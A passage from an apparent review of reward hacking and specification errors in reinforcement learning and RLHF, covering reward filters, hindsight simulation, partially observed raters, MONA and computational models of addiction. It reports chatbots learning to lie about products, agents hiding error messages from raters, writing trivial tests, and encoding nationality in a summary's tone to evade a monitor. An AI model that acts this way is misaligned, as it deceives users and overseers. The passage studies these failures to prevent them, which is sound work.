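The ordinary learners hacked the reward. With the filter, learners performed about as well in all seven tasks as a learner trained on the true reward, but training the robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

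Opryshko and colleagues also trained a simpler learner without the filter, and it did nearly as well. This learner stopped updating its reward model after the initial training and used the model's predictions in place of the observed rewards. It matched the learner trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Most of the protection in those five can therefore come from good early data and from not learning new rewards. The clearest evidence for the filter itself comes from the Absent Supervisor task, where nine of the ten runs without the filter did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward.

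The filter also had an advantage over a common defence against reward hacking, which is to penalise a learner for departing from a trusted initial policy. In Rocks and Diamonds, Opryshko and colleagues found that no penalty strength favoured the right behaviour over both the initial policy and the hack. A penalty strong enough to prevent the hack also prevented the learner from improving on the initial policy.

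### Tomato Watering

The other task in which the simpler method failed was Tomato Watering, where the filter worked only if the world model predicted the actual state of the tomatoes and not just what the learner would see. Suppose there are ten tomatoes and watering keeps seven of them wet. One copy of the learner waters the tomatoes, and the other stands in the bucket. If the model predicts what the learner will see, it predicts ten watered tomatoes for the second copy. The evaluator gives that copy 10 points per step and the first copy 7, so the learner accepts the experience that led to the bucket. If the model predicts the tomatoes' actual state, it predicts that they will dry out while the second copy stands in the bucket. That copy's score falls towards zero, and the learner rejects the experience.

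Opryshko and colleagues compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where they are. The result is good evidence that a fuller world model can help a learner avoid a wrong reward, because the two cases have the same observed reward and the same rule for accepting experience, and differ only in the world model.

But the researchers supplied that world model. They tested a learned one only in Box Moving, a task with no illusion to detect. There, a small network trained on 50 episodes of random exploration worked as well as the real environment.

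The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues suggests when a learner could acquire a suitable model of the tomatoes for itself. It discusses Bill Hibbard's proposal to compute rewards from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that learns to predict its future observations has a reason to keep track of the real state if that state will sometimes affect what it observes. If the tomatoes look dry again when the agent leaves the bucket, a model that tracked the drying would predict this better than one that didn't. The agent has no such reason to track a harm that never affects its observations. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may find beliefs that are mistakenly rewarded.

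### Clean early data and errors already learned

The filter is unreliable until the learner has trained on clean data, and without that training the learner did no better than an ordinary one. It needed little clean data, and in Box Moving 300 steps were enough for all ten runs. For the robots, the data came from random movements, which were unlikely to trigger the bonuses. For the grid worlds, the researchers made safe versions without the button, the bucket or the switch, and with the supervisor always present, which required knowing what the loopholes were. These versions play the same role as the safe states in the corrupt-reward theorem, where the agent can trust what it observes.

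The learner may also fail to apply what it learned from clean data to new conditions. When Opryshko and colleagues increased the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten, the filter became less consistent, although the change was only visual. The reward model's predictions had become inaccurate on the unfamiliar images.

If the early data contain the error, the filter lets it through. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A reward model trained on those points would predict them, so the filter would not reject the circling. On the fork with uncounted harm, a learner whose early data included R would predict 10 points and then five zeros. The rewards would always match its predictions, so the algorithm would never run a check. The guarantee wouldn't help either,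 because the true returns of R and S differ by 6. It therefore applies only if the evaluator is within 3 points of the truth, and this one overrates R by 15.

The filter can even reject a correction to the reward signal. Suppose the designers notice the harm and change the signal so that it subtracts 15 points at the end of R's corridor. The −15 is unexpected, so the algorithm makes its two forecasts. The copy that trains on the new experience switches to S, and the other copy continues to take R. The frozen evaluator still scores R at 10 and S at 1, so the learner discards the experience and continues to take R. The learner might accept a correction made in smaller steps, because a first penalty of 3 would leave R at 7 and both copies would still choose it.

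This learner behaves like the agent that avoids its user and goes on collecting rocks, but its behaviour is easier to correct. The filter is part of the training program, and the learner doesn't plan to defend it, so developers who know about the error can switch the filter off or retrain the evaluator. If they don't know, the learner will discard the evidence against R each time it appears.

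## Whether to wait for the consequences or shorten the learner's horizon

A learner that filters out surprising rewards is only as good as the rewards it started with. For chatbots, many of those rewards come from people who rate an answer as soon as they have read it. If the answer is advice, they rate it before anyone knows its consequences.

Suppose a chatbot advises travellers at the fork and recommends R. A traveller collects the 10 points and rates the advice highly, and the five penalties arrive after the chatbot has stopped collecting ratings. The harm reaches the traveller late, but no rating ever includes it, so the chatbot's reward has a specification error.

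Most reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works this way. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) traces this to the early experiments, which asked people for quick comparisons with little context, and warns that such judgements can mislead when consequences are delayed. According to *Position* (2026), commercial incentives add to the problem, because single-session ratings are cheap and companies want to keep users engaged, while hardly anyone measures long-term outcomes. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) names four areas where people might suffer long-term harm: thinking skills, relationships, emotional well-being, and sense of agency and identity.

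### Foresight value and hindsight value

Those three papers mostly argue from how the ratings are collected. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens to the people who follow the advice. It assumes that a rating of advice is partly a forecast of how the advice will turn out, and that the advice itself can change this forecast.

They define a user's utility as the total reward the user collects from the end of the conversation, at step k, until N steps later:

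U = Σ γᵗ × r(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world, a_t is what the user does, and r is the user's own reward, which the AI does not know in advance. The *foresight value* of a conversation is the utility expected under the user's beliefs when the conversation ends. The *hindsight value* is the utility expected under the beliefs of the AI's world model. What the chatbot said affects the user's beliefs, but it need not affect the world model's, because developers can leave the conversation out of the model's input.

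For example, a customer needs an 8K television, but none of the three on sale is 8K. Buying a suitable set at the best price is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot claims that the cheapest set is 8K and the customer is 90% sure that this is true, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the chatbot answers honestly, the customer buys nothing, and the value is 0. Training on foresight therefore rewards the lie. If the world model includes the specifications, the hindsight value of the lie is −1, so training on hindsight rewards the honest answer.

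### Training on simulated outcomes

Letting people live with bad advice before they rate it would be slow and often unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) and published it in the 2026 Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

In the experiments, a language model plays a customer who consults the chatbots of two stores and decides what to buy from each. In ordinary training, the simulated customer then says which store gave the better service. In RLHS, a world model first simulates the consequences of each purchase, and the customer compares the stores after seeing them. The customer learns only some of the facts under *partial hindsight*, such as whether the chosen item meets the requirement, and all of them under *oracle hindsight*.

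Liang and colleagues used three settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. The chatbot saw a table listing the price and eight features of each of three options, while the customer had to ask about the features and sometimes the prices. Some table entries were unspecified, so an honest chatbot sometimes had to say it didn't know.

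The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and served as the world model. Each setting had 10,000 pairs of conversations for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 test cases. Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots mainly with PPO and DPO. In PPO, the chatbot generates new answers and learns from the scores of a *reward model*, a network trained to predict the customer's preferences. In DPO, the chatbot learns directly from the recorded preferences.

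The measure of utility follows the television example, except that a suitable purchase earns the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first earns 1 and buying the second earns 1,438 / 1,860 ≈ 0.77. These are the marketplace results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

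| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. By the end, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, even though they would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to say that products had features they lacked. PPO did significantly more damage than DPO, perhaps because it lets the chatbot search for new answers that score well. Partial hindsight made utility positive, but still well below 1, the utility of the best suitable purchase. The restaurant and course settings showed the same pattern.

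Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, who shopped in ten of the marketplace scenarios. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on partial hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and chose to keep or return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

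| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are nearly equal, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The study is good evidence that the simulated training carries over to real people, although the participants were shopping to meet assigned requirements and the chatbots' replies were prepared in advance. The harm it tested is also easy to describe and soon comes to light, since a buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution.

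### Errors in the world model

More importantly for the value of world models, Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation need not be accurate, because its errors do not depend on the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort it.

Honesty can still score higher than lying when the world model makes random errors. Suppose the model misreports whether a purchase was suitable with probability e. When no television is suitable, a lie that leads to a purchase has an average simulated utility of −(1 − e) + e = 2e − 1, while honesty still gives 0. Honesty therefore scores higher as long as e is below one half. At an error rate of 20%, the lie averages −0.6. In one test, Liang and colleagues replaced the 70B world model with Llama-2-7B, the same small model they were training. Utility after PPO was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger world model and −0.71 for immediate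 feedback.

The chatbot can still gain from systematic errors in the world model. As Liang and colleagues say, the model's errors are independent of the chatbot's words. But they do depend on which purchase the customer makes, and the chatbot can change that. If the world model wrongly predicts that every television of one brand has 8K resolution, the chatbot gains by recommending that brand.

An omitted harm is a systematic error of this kind. If the world model leaves out the five penalties after R, the simulated traveller receives 10 points and then walks down a harmless corridor. The hindsight value of recommending R is 10, so the chatbot recommends R every time. The method also fails if the simulated harm falls on somebody else and the traveller doesn't care about it.

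Liang and colleagues report a failure that shows this on a small scale. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, and the listing for a third, at $584, did not specify. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that the cheapest model had them, while the one trained on partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, which the customer bought. The customer's utility was 770 / 950 ≈ 0.81, a much smaller loss than from an unsuitable purchase. But partial hindsight did not reveal the alternatives, so a simulated customer would have had no reason to object to overpaying by $180. The training had removed the incentive to lie about a product's features but left an incentive to conceal cheaper options.

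Simulating further ahead does not solve this. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator observes N steps of real consequences, the difference in utility between two options over those steps is within

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

of the full difference, where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −3 and 10, it takes 713 steps to guarantee an error below 1. This is a worst case, and six steps are enough on the fork. The bound limits the effect of harm that comes after the simulation stops. It does not limit the effect of harm that the simulation leaves out.

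### Raters who see only part of what happened

Waiting for the consequences also doesn't help if the rater can't see them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses RLHF with raters who see only part of an agent's work, such as a log file. The agent itself sees everything, unlike in the case of unseen harm on the fork, where the learner could not tell the two corridors apart.

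In this model, a rater who sees a log considers every sequence of events that could have produced it and judges the log by their average return, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each sequence is. The learner treats this judgement as the return of what actually happened. With unlimited comparisons, it learns the policy that looks best to the rater.

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs them. The drivers alone are worth 1. If the CUDA installation succeeds, the total is 11, and if it fails, −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, which doesn't change the total for a success but lowers the total for a failure to −5, because the user dislikes hidden failures. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

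After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the drivers are in place, just as it would if the agent had stopped there. A rater who considers the two explanations equally likely would value such a log at (1 − 5) / 2 = −2. The rater would value an honest failure at −4, so hiding the error improves the rating.

| Policy | True average return | Average return as it appears to the rater |
|---|---|---|
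| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training therefore selects the agent that hides its errors unless the rater is more than five-sixths sure that such a log conceals a failure.

Suspicion can also lead a rater to reward the wrong behavior. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so that trying it and showing any errors averages −2.5 and the agent should stop after the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure values that log at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. The agent then gets a better rating by trying the installation and showing the errors, even though the installation usually fails.

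Lang and colleagues call the first problem *deceptive inflation*, where the agent looks better by making the rater overestimate its work more. They call the second *overjustification*, where the agent gives up true return so that the rater underestimates its work less. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, at least one of these problems occurs whenever training on such ratings selects a suboptimal policy instead of a truly optimal one.

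Lang and colleagues tested whether a learner could allow for what the rater can't see by giving it the rater's exact beliefs in four small cases. It found the best policy in three of them, whereas ordinary training found it in none. It failed in the case shown in the table, where a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The learner therefore can't infer from the rater's choices how much the rater would value each kind of success separately. Several rewards fit the ratings equally well, including some that favour hiding errors, and more ratings of the same logs would not settle which is right.

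### Retraining on new feedback

Developers often collect new ratings during training and retrain the reward model on them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this process can reinforce the reward model's errors, even though it should help correct them, because an agent that finds an overrated kind of answer will produce many examples of it for people to mark down.

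The agent's answers become the reward model's next training data, so the agent affects how the reward model will score answers later. Standard training ignores this effect and maximises the current score. The agent moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and fitting the reward model to those answers can distort its other scores. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting decline *alignment collapse*. They show mathematically that an agent which took the effect into account would maximise the current score plus a second term. A simplified version of the corrected score is

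r − c × (r − U) × g²,

where r is the current score, U is the answer's true utility, g measures how strongly the score responds to retraining, and c sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a flattering answer scores 6 but is worth 2, and a plain one scores 5 and is worth 5. Standard training prefers the flattering answer. With c = 0.5 and g = 1, its corrected score is 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4, and the plain answer wins.

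The formula requires the true utility, which developers don't have, so Gauthier and colleagues also tested a variant that estimates the error from the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining lowered an answer's score, the reward model was probably overrating it.

In a simulation with a known true utility, the standard learner first approached the best behaviour and then drifted away, while a learner with the correction reached it. Gauthier and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds, using a frozen copy of the model in place of human raters. Another language model compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Excluding ties, the version that used the stand-in raters' true preferences beat standard training 63% of the time, and the version that estimated the error won 55% of the time. The second advantage is small, and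 the experiment is small by current standards.

Collapse is also not inevitable. In the simulations, it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true utility, and a larger reward model could make standard training work much better. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that learners tended to exploit errors less over successive rounds, as the reward model came closer to the true preferences. But the gains shrank with each round, and learners that had exploited the reward model early often failed to recover unless the researchers restarted them from the original model.

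In Byrnes's argument, an agent that predicted its user's complaint hid the harm. Foresight has the opposite effect here because Gauthier and colleagues' agent cannot deceive the raters, so it gains nothing lasting from an overrated answer. Their correction also depends on the raters being right. If everyone who rates the recommendation of R misses the five penalties, retraining never lowers its score, so the estimated error is zero and the correction does nothing.

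### Rewarding single steps

All the methods so far try to give the learner better information about consequences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead propose not training the agent on the later consequences of its actions, a method they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

An ordinary learner chooses an action for its immediate reward plus the value of everything that follows. A MONA agent chooses the action a in state s that maximises

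r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the *approval*, an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer gives this judgement without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose individual steps look good to the overseer.

This removes the incentive for what Farquhar and colleagues call *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an early step sets up a later one and neither would earn the reward alone. In the earlier example with ten visits to the fork, an agent gave up 1 point per visit to hide R's harm from its user, because hiding it protected later rewards. If each visit is one step and the overseer sees no merit in hiding the harm, a MONA agent would get 10 points for taking R openly and 9 for hiding the harm, so it takes R openly and the user can correct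 it.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first two, the agent was the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and both kinds of training used the same rewards for each step. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step also affected what the agent learned about the first step.

**Writing tests and code.** The agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A language model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. The ordinary learner learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent scored lower on the reward signal but wrote much better programs, as judged by separate tests.

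The agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average a reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary learner exceeded this by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored close to the 0.4 limit, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its decisions.

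In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and the episode ends if a camera sees the box go in. Ordinary learners blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in for double the reward. MONA agents pushed in only one. In a separate test, MONA also trained the trick out of an agent that had learned it.

The first two results are strong evidence about the mechanism, because the overseer got no extra information and did not have to detect the cheating. The grid world is weaker evidence that an overseer could guide such an agent in practice, because the researchers calculated the overseer's approval from a policy that was optimal for the true reward. However, they found that even very noisy approval could work if the agent looked a few steps further ahead.

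MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. A chatbot can still flatter a user in one reply, and a programming agent can write code that returns the expected answer to each test without computing it. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps short enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately.

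The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. For this reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and presented it as preparation for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They also prove that the drawback is limited when the approval equals the value of following some expert's policy afterwards, because the agent then earns at least as much of the reward signal as that expert.

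Shortening the horizon also prevents the learner from using experience to correct late harm, as the fork shows. Suppose the reward signal includes all five penalties. An ordinary Q-learner eventually learns that R is worth −5, but a MONA agent with no approval term compares only the immediate rewards, 10 for R and 1 for the alternative, and takes R forever. To prevent this, the overseer has to know about the penalties and set the approval for R below −9.

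### Approval based on simulated outcomes

If the overseer uses a simulation to supply the missing foresight, the agent can learn to cheat again, even when it still trains on single steps. Farquhar and colleagues tried something close to this with the loan applications. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen copy of the language model made the decision, and the agent received the resulting reward as its approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to decide by nationality.

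Farquhar and colleagues cite this as a warning about hindsight feedback in general, including Liang and colleagues' version. They would rather base approval on foresight and handle flattery and other single-step cheating with other methods, such as tools that help overseers evaluate answers.

The two experiments are compatible because they differ in how well the reward measured the outcome. In the marketplace, the simulated customer judged a purchase by a requirement that mattered but forecast the outcome wrongly, and showing the outcome corrected the forecast. In the loan task, the reward for the final decision was misspecified because it favoured discrimination, and simulating the decision accurately passed that error back to the first step. Hindsight therefore helps when people would judge the outcome correctly if they saw it, but it can do harm when the measure of the outcome is wrong.

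### Who has to foresee the harm

Hindsight simulation assumes that the world model can predict the harm and that the rater will recognise it in the simulation. MONA assumes that the overseer can predict the harm from the action alone. This table shows what each method does on the fork if the rater accepts the simulated outcome and the overseer has no other help.

| Who predicts the harm after R | Choice with hindsight simulation | Choice with MONA |
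|---|---|---|
| World model and overseer | S | S |
| World model only | S | R |
| Overseer only | R | S |
| Neither | R | R |

The situation in the second row favours hindsight simulation, and it may become more common as AI systems learn to predict things that people can't. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve with better world models for this reason. But an agent that plans over many steps could exploit errors in the simulation, and MONA removes much of the incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could consult a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market. They add that the predictor might forecast a high reward without revealing that the agent would get it by cheating.

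In the last row, neither method can correct the error until somebody observes the real harm. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* proposes collecting feedback from users over a longer period, which could reveal consequences that nobody thought to simulate. Developers could use that feedback to improve the world model or to inform the overseer. Turning it directly into rewards for an agent's whole course of action would restore the incentive for multi-step cheating that MONA removes.

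It is still unknown how far approval can depend on outcomes before this happens. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the original difference between MONA and ordinary training and has begun to test approval learned from data. Farquhar and colleagues expect safety to decline gradually as approval follows outcomes more closely, ending in ordinary reinforcement learning when the overseer waits for the final reward and passes it back to each step.

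## What happens when the world model or the planning is limited

On the fork, a planner can correct its estimate of R after a single trip. In more realistic settings, the harm that follows a tempting action can unfold through many possible sequences of events, and a planner has limited time to evaluate them and limited experience to learn them from.

In simulations and in experiments on people, some partial world models help a great deal in correcting the error, while others leave the learner worse off than it would be without them. A learner with half of the full model therefore does not necessarily make the mistake about half as often.

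### Planning with too few updates

Ognibene, Fiore and Gu (2019), in *Addiction beyond pharmacological effects*, set out to explain addictions that involve no drug, such as gambling and video gaming. Redish's model does not easily cover these because it relies on a drug that raises dopamine directly. Ognibene and colleagues also doubted that addicted people merely lack information, because giving them the facts should then stop relapse. They proposed that the consequences are too complicated for people to explore and work out.

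The simulated environment has 22 states. Eight of them form a row, and the agent starts at the fourth. The left end gives a "healthy" reward of 1, after which the agent returns to the start. The right end gives a reward of 10, but the agent then has to pass through a region made up of the other 14 states. It typically loses 1.2 points per step there, and its actions have unpredictable results. Only one action, in one particular state, gives a good chance of getting out, and the agent loses 4 points by taking it. An agent that spent ten steps in this region before leaving would lose 12 + 4 = 16 points, for a net loss of 6 after the reward of 10.

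Each agent combines ordinary Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount of 0.9, with a planner that builds a world model from the agent's experience. At every step, the planner resets all its values to zero and makes a fixed number of updates. Each update recalculates the value of one state from the current values of the states that might follow it. A full calculation takes about 5,000 updates, but most of the agents can make only 50.

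In the fork example, the number of updates a planner needs depends on their order. If all the values start at zero, a planner that works backwards from the end of R's corridor reaches the correct value of −5 in six updates. If it makes the same six updates in the opposite order, it values R at 10, because it updates R before calculating any of the harm. In a region with many branches, no single order works for every path, and a planner that stops early will usually miss some of the losses.

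The agent then averages the two estimates for each action:

Q = β × Q_planning + (1 − β) × Q_model-free

The weight β ranges from 0, for an agent that uses only stored values, to 1, for one that only plans. The agent takes the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. Ognibene and colleagues classified an agent as addicted if it visited the reward of 10 more often than the reward of 1.

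Nearly every agent soon settled on one of the two rewards. Those that became addicted did so in fewer than 100 steps, and the others reached stable healthy behaviour in fewer than 300. The number of planning updates made a large difference to how many became addicted:

| Planning updates per step | Addicted after 1,000 steps | Addicted after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | up to 90% |
| 500 | up to 20% | 0% |

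The agents in the second row only planned. They corrected late harm with a tenth of the updates needed for a full calculation, so planning doesn't have to be complete to correct it.

With 50 updates, however, more experience made the agents worse, especially those that relied mainly on planning. Ognibene and colleagues attribute this to poor models combined with limited planning. The agents may also have done worse because learning more about the harmful region gave them more states to evaluate with the same 50 updates.

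Agents that relied mainly on stored values did better than that, although more than a third were still addicted after 10,000 steps. An agent could therefore be worse off at that point with a weak planner than without one. In longer runs, purely model-free agents took around 100,000 steps to recover, and most of the addicted ones had switched to the healthy reward by 200,000.

The slow recovery also shows that the discount did not cause the addiction, because the model-free agents came to prefer the healthy reward while using the same discount throughout. Ognibene and colleagues avoided heavy discounting because an agent that hardly cared about later losses would be right, by its own standard, to take the reward of 10. Such an agent would not explain why addicted people often feel unable to stop.

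### Mixing planning with stored values

Agents that gave some weight to both model-free and model-based learning resisted addiction better than those that used only one. *A Multilevel Computational Characterization of Endophenotypes in Addiction* (Fiore, Ognibene and colleagues, 2018) had earlier reported the same pattern in this type of learner and in a simulation of brain circuits. That study assumed that a drug distorted the learning signal, so mixing the two methods seems to help with or without a drug.

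Averaging the planned and stored values can help, probably because the two methods make different errors. Suppose a limited planner estimates the value of R at 10, long experience has lowered its stored value to −5, and both methods estimate the value of S at 1. If planning has weight β, the average for R is 15β − 5, so the agent rejects R as long as β is below 0.4. Averaging does not help if both estimates are too high.

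The same example suggests how someone could relapse after learning better habits. The stored value is correct, but the planner can still put R at 10 whenever it stops too early. Ognibene and colleagues suggest that this contributes to craving, and that stress makes it worse by temporarily reducing a person's capacity to plan. On this account, good habits can protect against bad plans, though planning is usually described as the process that corrects habits.

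### How early choices keep the model poor

Two identical agents in the same environment could end up with opposite preferences because of a few random early steps. An agent that finds the reward of 10 early returns to it often and spends little time on the rest of the environment. Its model of the alternatives therefore stays poor and gives it little reason to try them. Ognibene and colleagues conclude that the stronger the addiction, the more compromised the model becomes.

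Random actions can be slow to correct a model because the agent usually needs several of them to reach the alternative. The healthy reward is three moves from the start, and the agent has nine actions to choose from. If its estimates favour the reward of 10 everywhere along the row, each move towards the healthy reward requires a random step that picks the right action, which has a probability of 0.1 / 9, or one in 90. The probability of three such steps in a row is about one in 730,000. The probability would often be higher in practice, since the agents could sometimes skip states and few would have such uniformly bad estimates, but a constant 10% of random actions can still take a very long time to correct a model.

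To test this explanation, Ognibene and colleagues varied how long the agents explored before the reward of 10 became available. Extending this safe period from 50 steps to 200 or 1,000 made addiction substantially less likely at every value of β. The agents still reached the reward of 10 now and then through random actions, but they were protected because they already knew a good alternative. Agents that only planned or only used stored values kept some tendency towards addiction even after the longest safe period.

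The protection could also fail when the environment changed. In another version, the row had a third, empty branch, and after 2,500 steps the healthy reward moved to the end of it. Agents that had behaved well until then had to explore again, and a significant share became addicted. Purely planning agents soon switched to the reward of 10, while those with some model-free control gave up their old route gradually and then went to one reward or the other. Responding quickly to change helps planners in devaluation experiments, but here it led them to the wrong reward, because that was the best one their limited planning could find.

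These percentages all depend on the details of one small simulated environment, so they show that the mechanism can work, but not how common it is. In their review, *Computational models of behavioral addictions*, Kato, Shimomura and colleagues (2022) note that nobody had yet tested the mechanism in experiments designed for it. As indirect evidence, they cite findings that gamblers explore options they are uncertain about less than other people do, although they make about as many random choices. This fits the loop, but it could also mean that people who explore less are more likely to take up gambling.

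Kato and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation in which a gambler's world model splits one situation into two, one for winning and one for losing. As in Pisupati and colleagues' account of relapse, later losses then do not change the value of the winning situation.

### The hot stove effect

A learner can also keep making a poor choice because it has wrongly rejected a better one, like the learner that settled on R after a few unlucky tries of S. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. They show that the effect biases even learners with no dislike of risk against risky and unfamiliar options.

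For example, suppose a learner can take S, which it knows is worth 1, or a gamble that pays 10 or −6 with equal probability. The gamble is the better choice because it is worth 2 on average. The learner tries it once and afterwards picks whichever option has the higher average so far. Half of all learners lose on the first try and never gamble again. Another eighth win once and then lose twice, which lowers their average to −0.67, so they stop too. Within three tries, five in eight learners have permanently rejected the better option.

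Those who win first make the opposite error and value the gamble at 10 when it is worth 2. But they keep playing, and further results lower their estimate. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners that choose an apparently bad option less often without dropping it completely. These learners still collect less evidence about the options they undervalue, so the bias remains.

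The agents that Ognibene and colleagues simulated overvalued the reward of 10 and did not quickly correct this, even though they kept taking it. There were two reasons. First, repeating an action lowers its estimated value only if the learner can connect the later losses to the action. Q-learning did this very slowly, and a planner with 50 updates often did not do it at all. Second, in a version of the hot stove effect, the agents knew too little about the healthy reward to see that it was better.

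Continued sampling is therefore a good way to correct the value of an overvalued action when the learner can trace the bad effects back to that action. It helps much less when those effects are scattered over many later states, and it doesn't help at all with an undervalued action that the learner has stopped taking.

Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning protects against the hot stove effect by making a learner more willing to try risky and new options, but also makes the learner more likely to persist with options that are bad in both the short and the long run. On the fork, a lower learning rate makes the learner less likely to abandon S after a few unlucky tries, but it also delays the correction of R, which took 42 tries at a learning rate of 0.1.

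### Cues about the hidden state

Ognibene and colleagues suggest that treatment could make the structure of a person's situation simpler or more explicit, so that the person can more easily take the later losses into account. Psychologists had already tried something similar with students in a game called Farming on Mars.

The player repeatedly chooses one of two robots, each of which produces oxygen, and tries to produce as much as possible over the whole game. The Short-term robot always produces more on the current trial. But both robots' output depends on how often the player chose the Long-term robot on the last nine trials. If that number is h, the payoffs are

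Short-term robot: 40 + 70 × h / 9
Long-term robot: 30 + 70 × h / 9.

These numbers come from Zaval and Gureckis (2010), *The Impact of Perceptual Aliasing on Exploration and Learning*. The paper prints the two formulas the other way round, which contradicts its own description of the game. Choosing the Long-term robot lowers the immediate payoff by 10 points and adds about 7.8 points to each of the next nine payoffs, a total of 70. Always choosing it earns 100 points per trial, while always choosing the Short-term robot earns 40.

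The number h is the hidden state. A player who doesn't track it sees payoffs rise and fall for no obvious reason, while the Short-term robot looks better every time. In *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, Gureckis and Love (2009) gave some players a row of ten lights, one for each possible value of h. These players learned the better strategy more often than players without the lights. The benefit was greater when the lights were arranged so that players could generalise from one state to the next. Otto, Gureckis and colleagues (2009), in *Navigating through abstract decision spaces*, also found that cues matching the states one to one helped players.

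The lights help by separating situations that otherwise look the same, not by making people plan further ahead. Even a model-free learner benefits from this, and Gureckis and Love explain their results with a model based on Q-learning. On the fork, a memory of the last choice similarly remedies unseen harm by giving the two corridors separate values. The state information has to be reliable, though. In a companion paper, *Learning in noise*, Gureckis and Love (2009) found that noise in the state cues impaired learning more than an equivalent amount in the rewards.

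Zaval and Gureckis tested what happens when the cues show only part of the state. They analysed the choices of 180 students, who each played 500 trials with zero, two, five or ten lights. The instructions did not explain the lights. With two lights, each one covered five states. With five, the active light moved round a circle twice as h went from 0 to 9, so each light stood for two quite different states.

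Players with ten lights chose the Long-term robot significantly more often than those with two or five. The relationship between the number of lights and performance was U-shaped, and only the group with five lights did not choose the Long-term robot significantly more often than chance. Players with no lights did nearly as well as those with ten, and the difference just missed significance (p = 0.06). The experiment is therefore better evidence that misleading partial cues hurt performance than that complete cues improve it.

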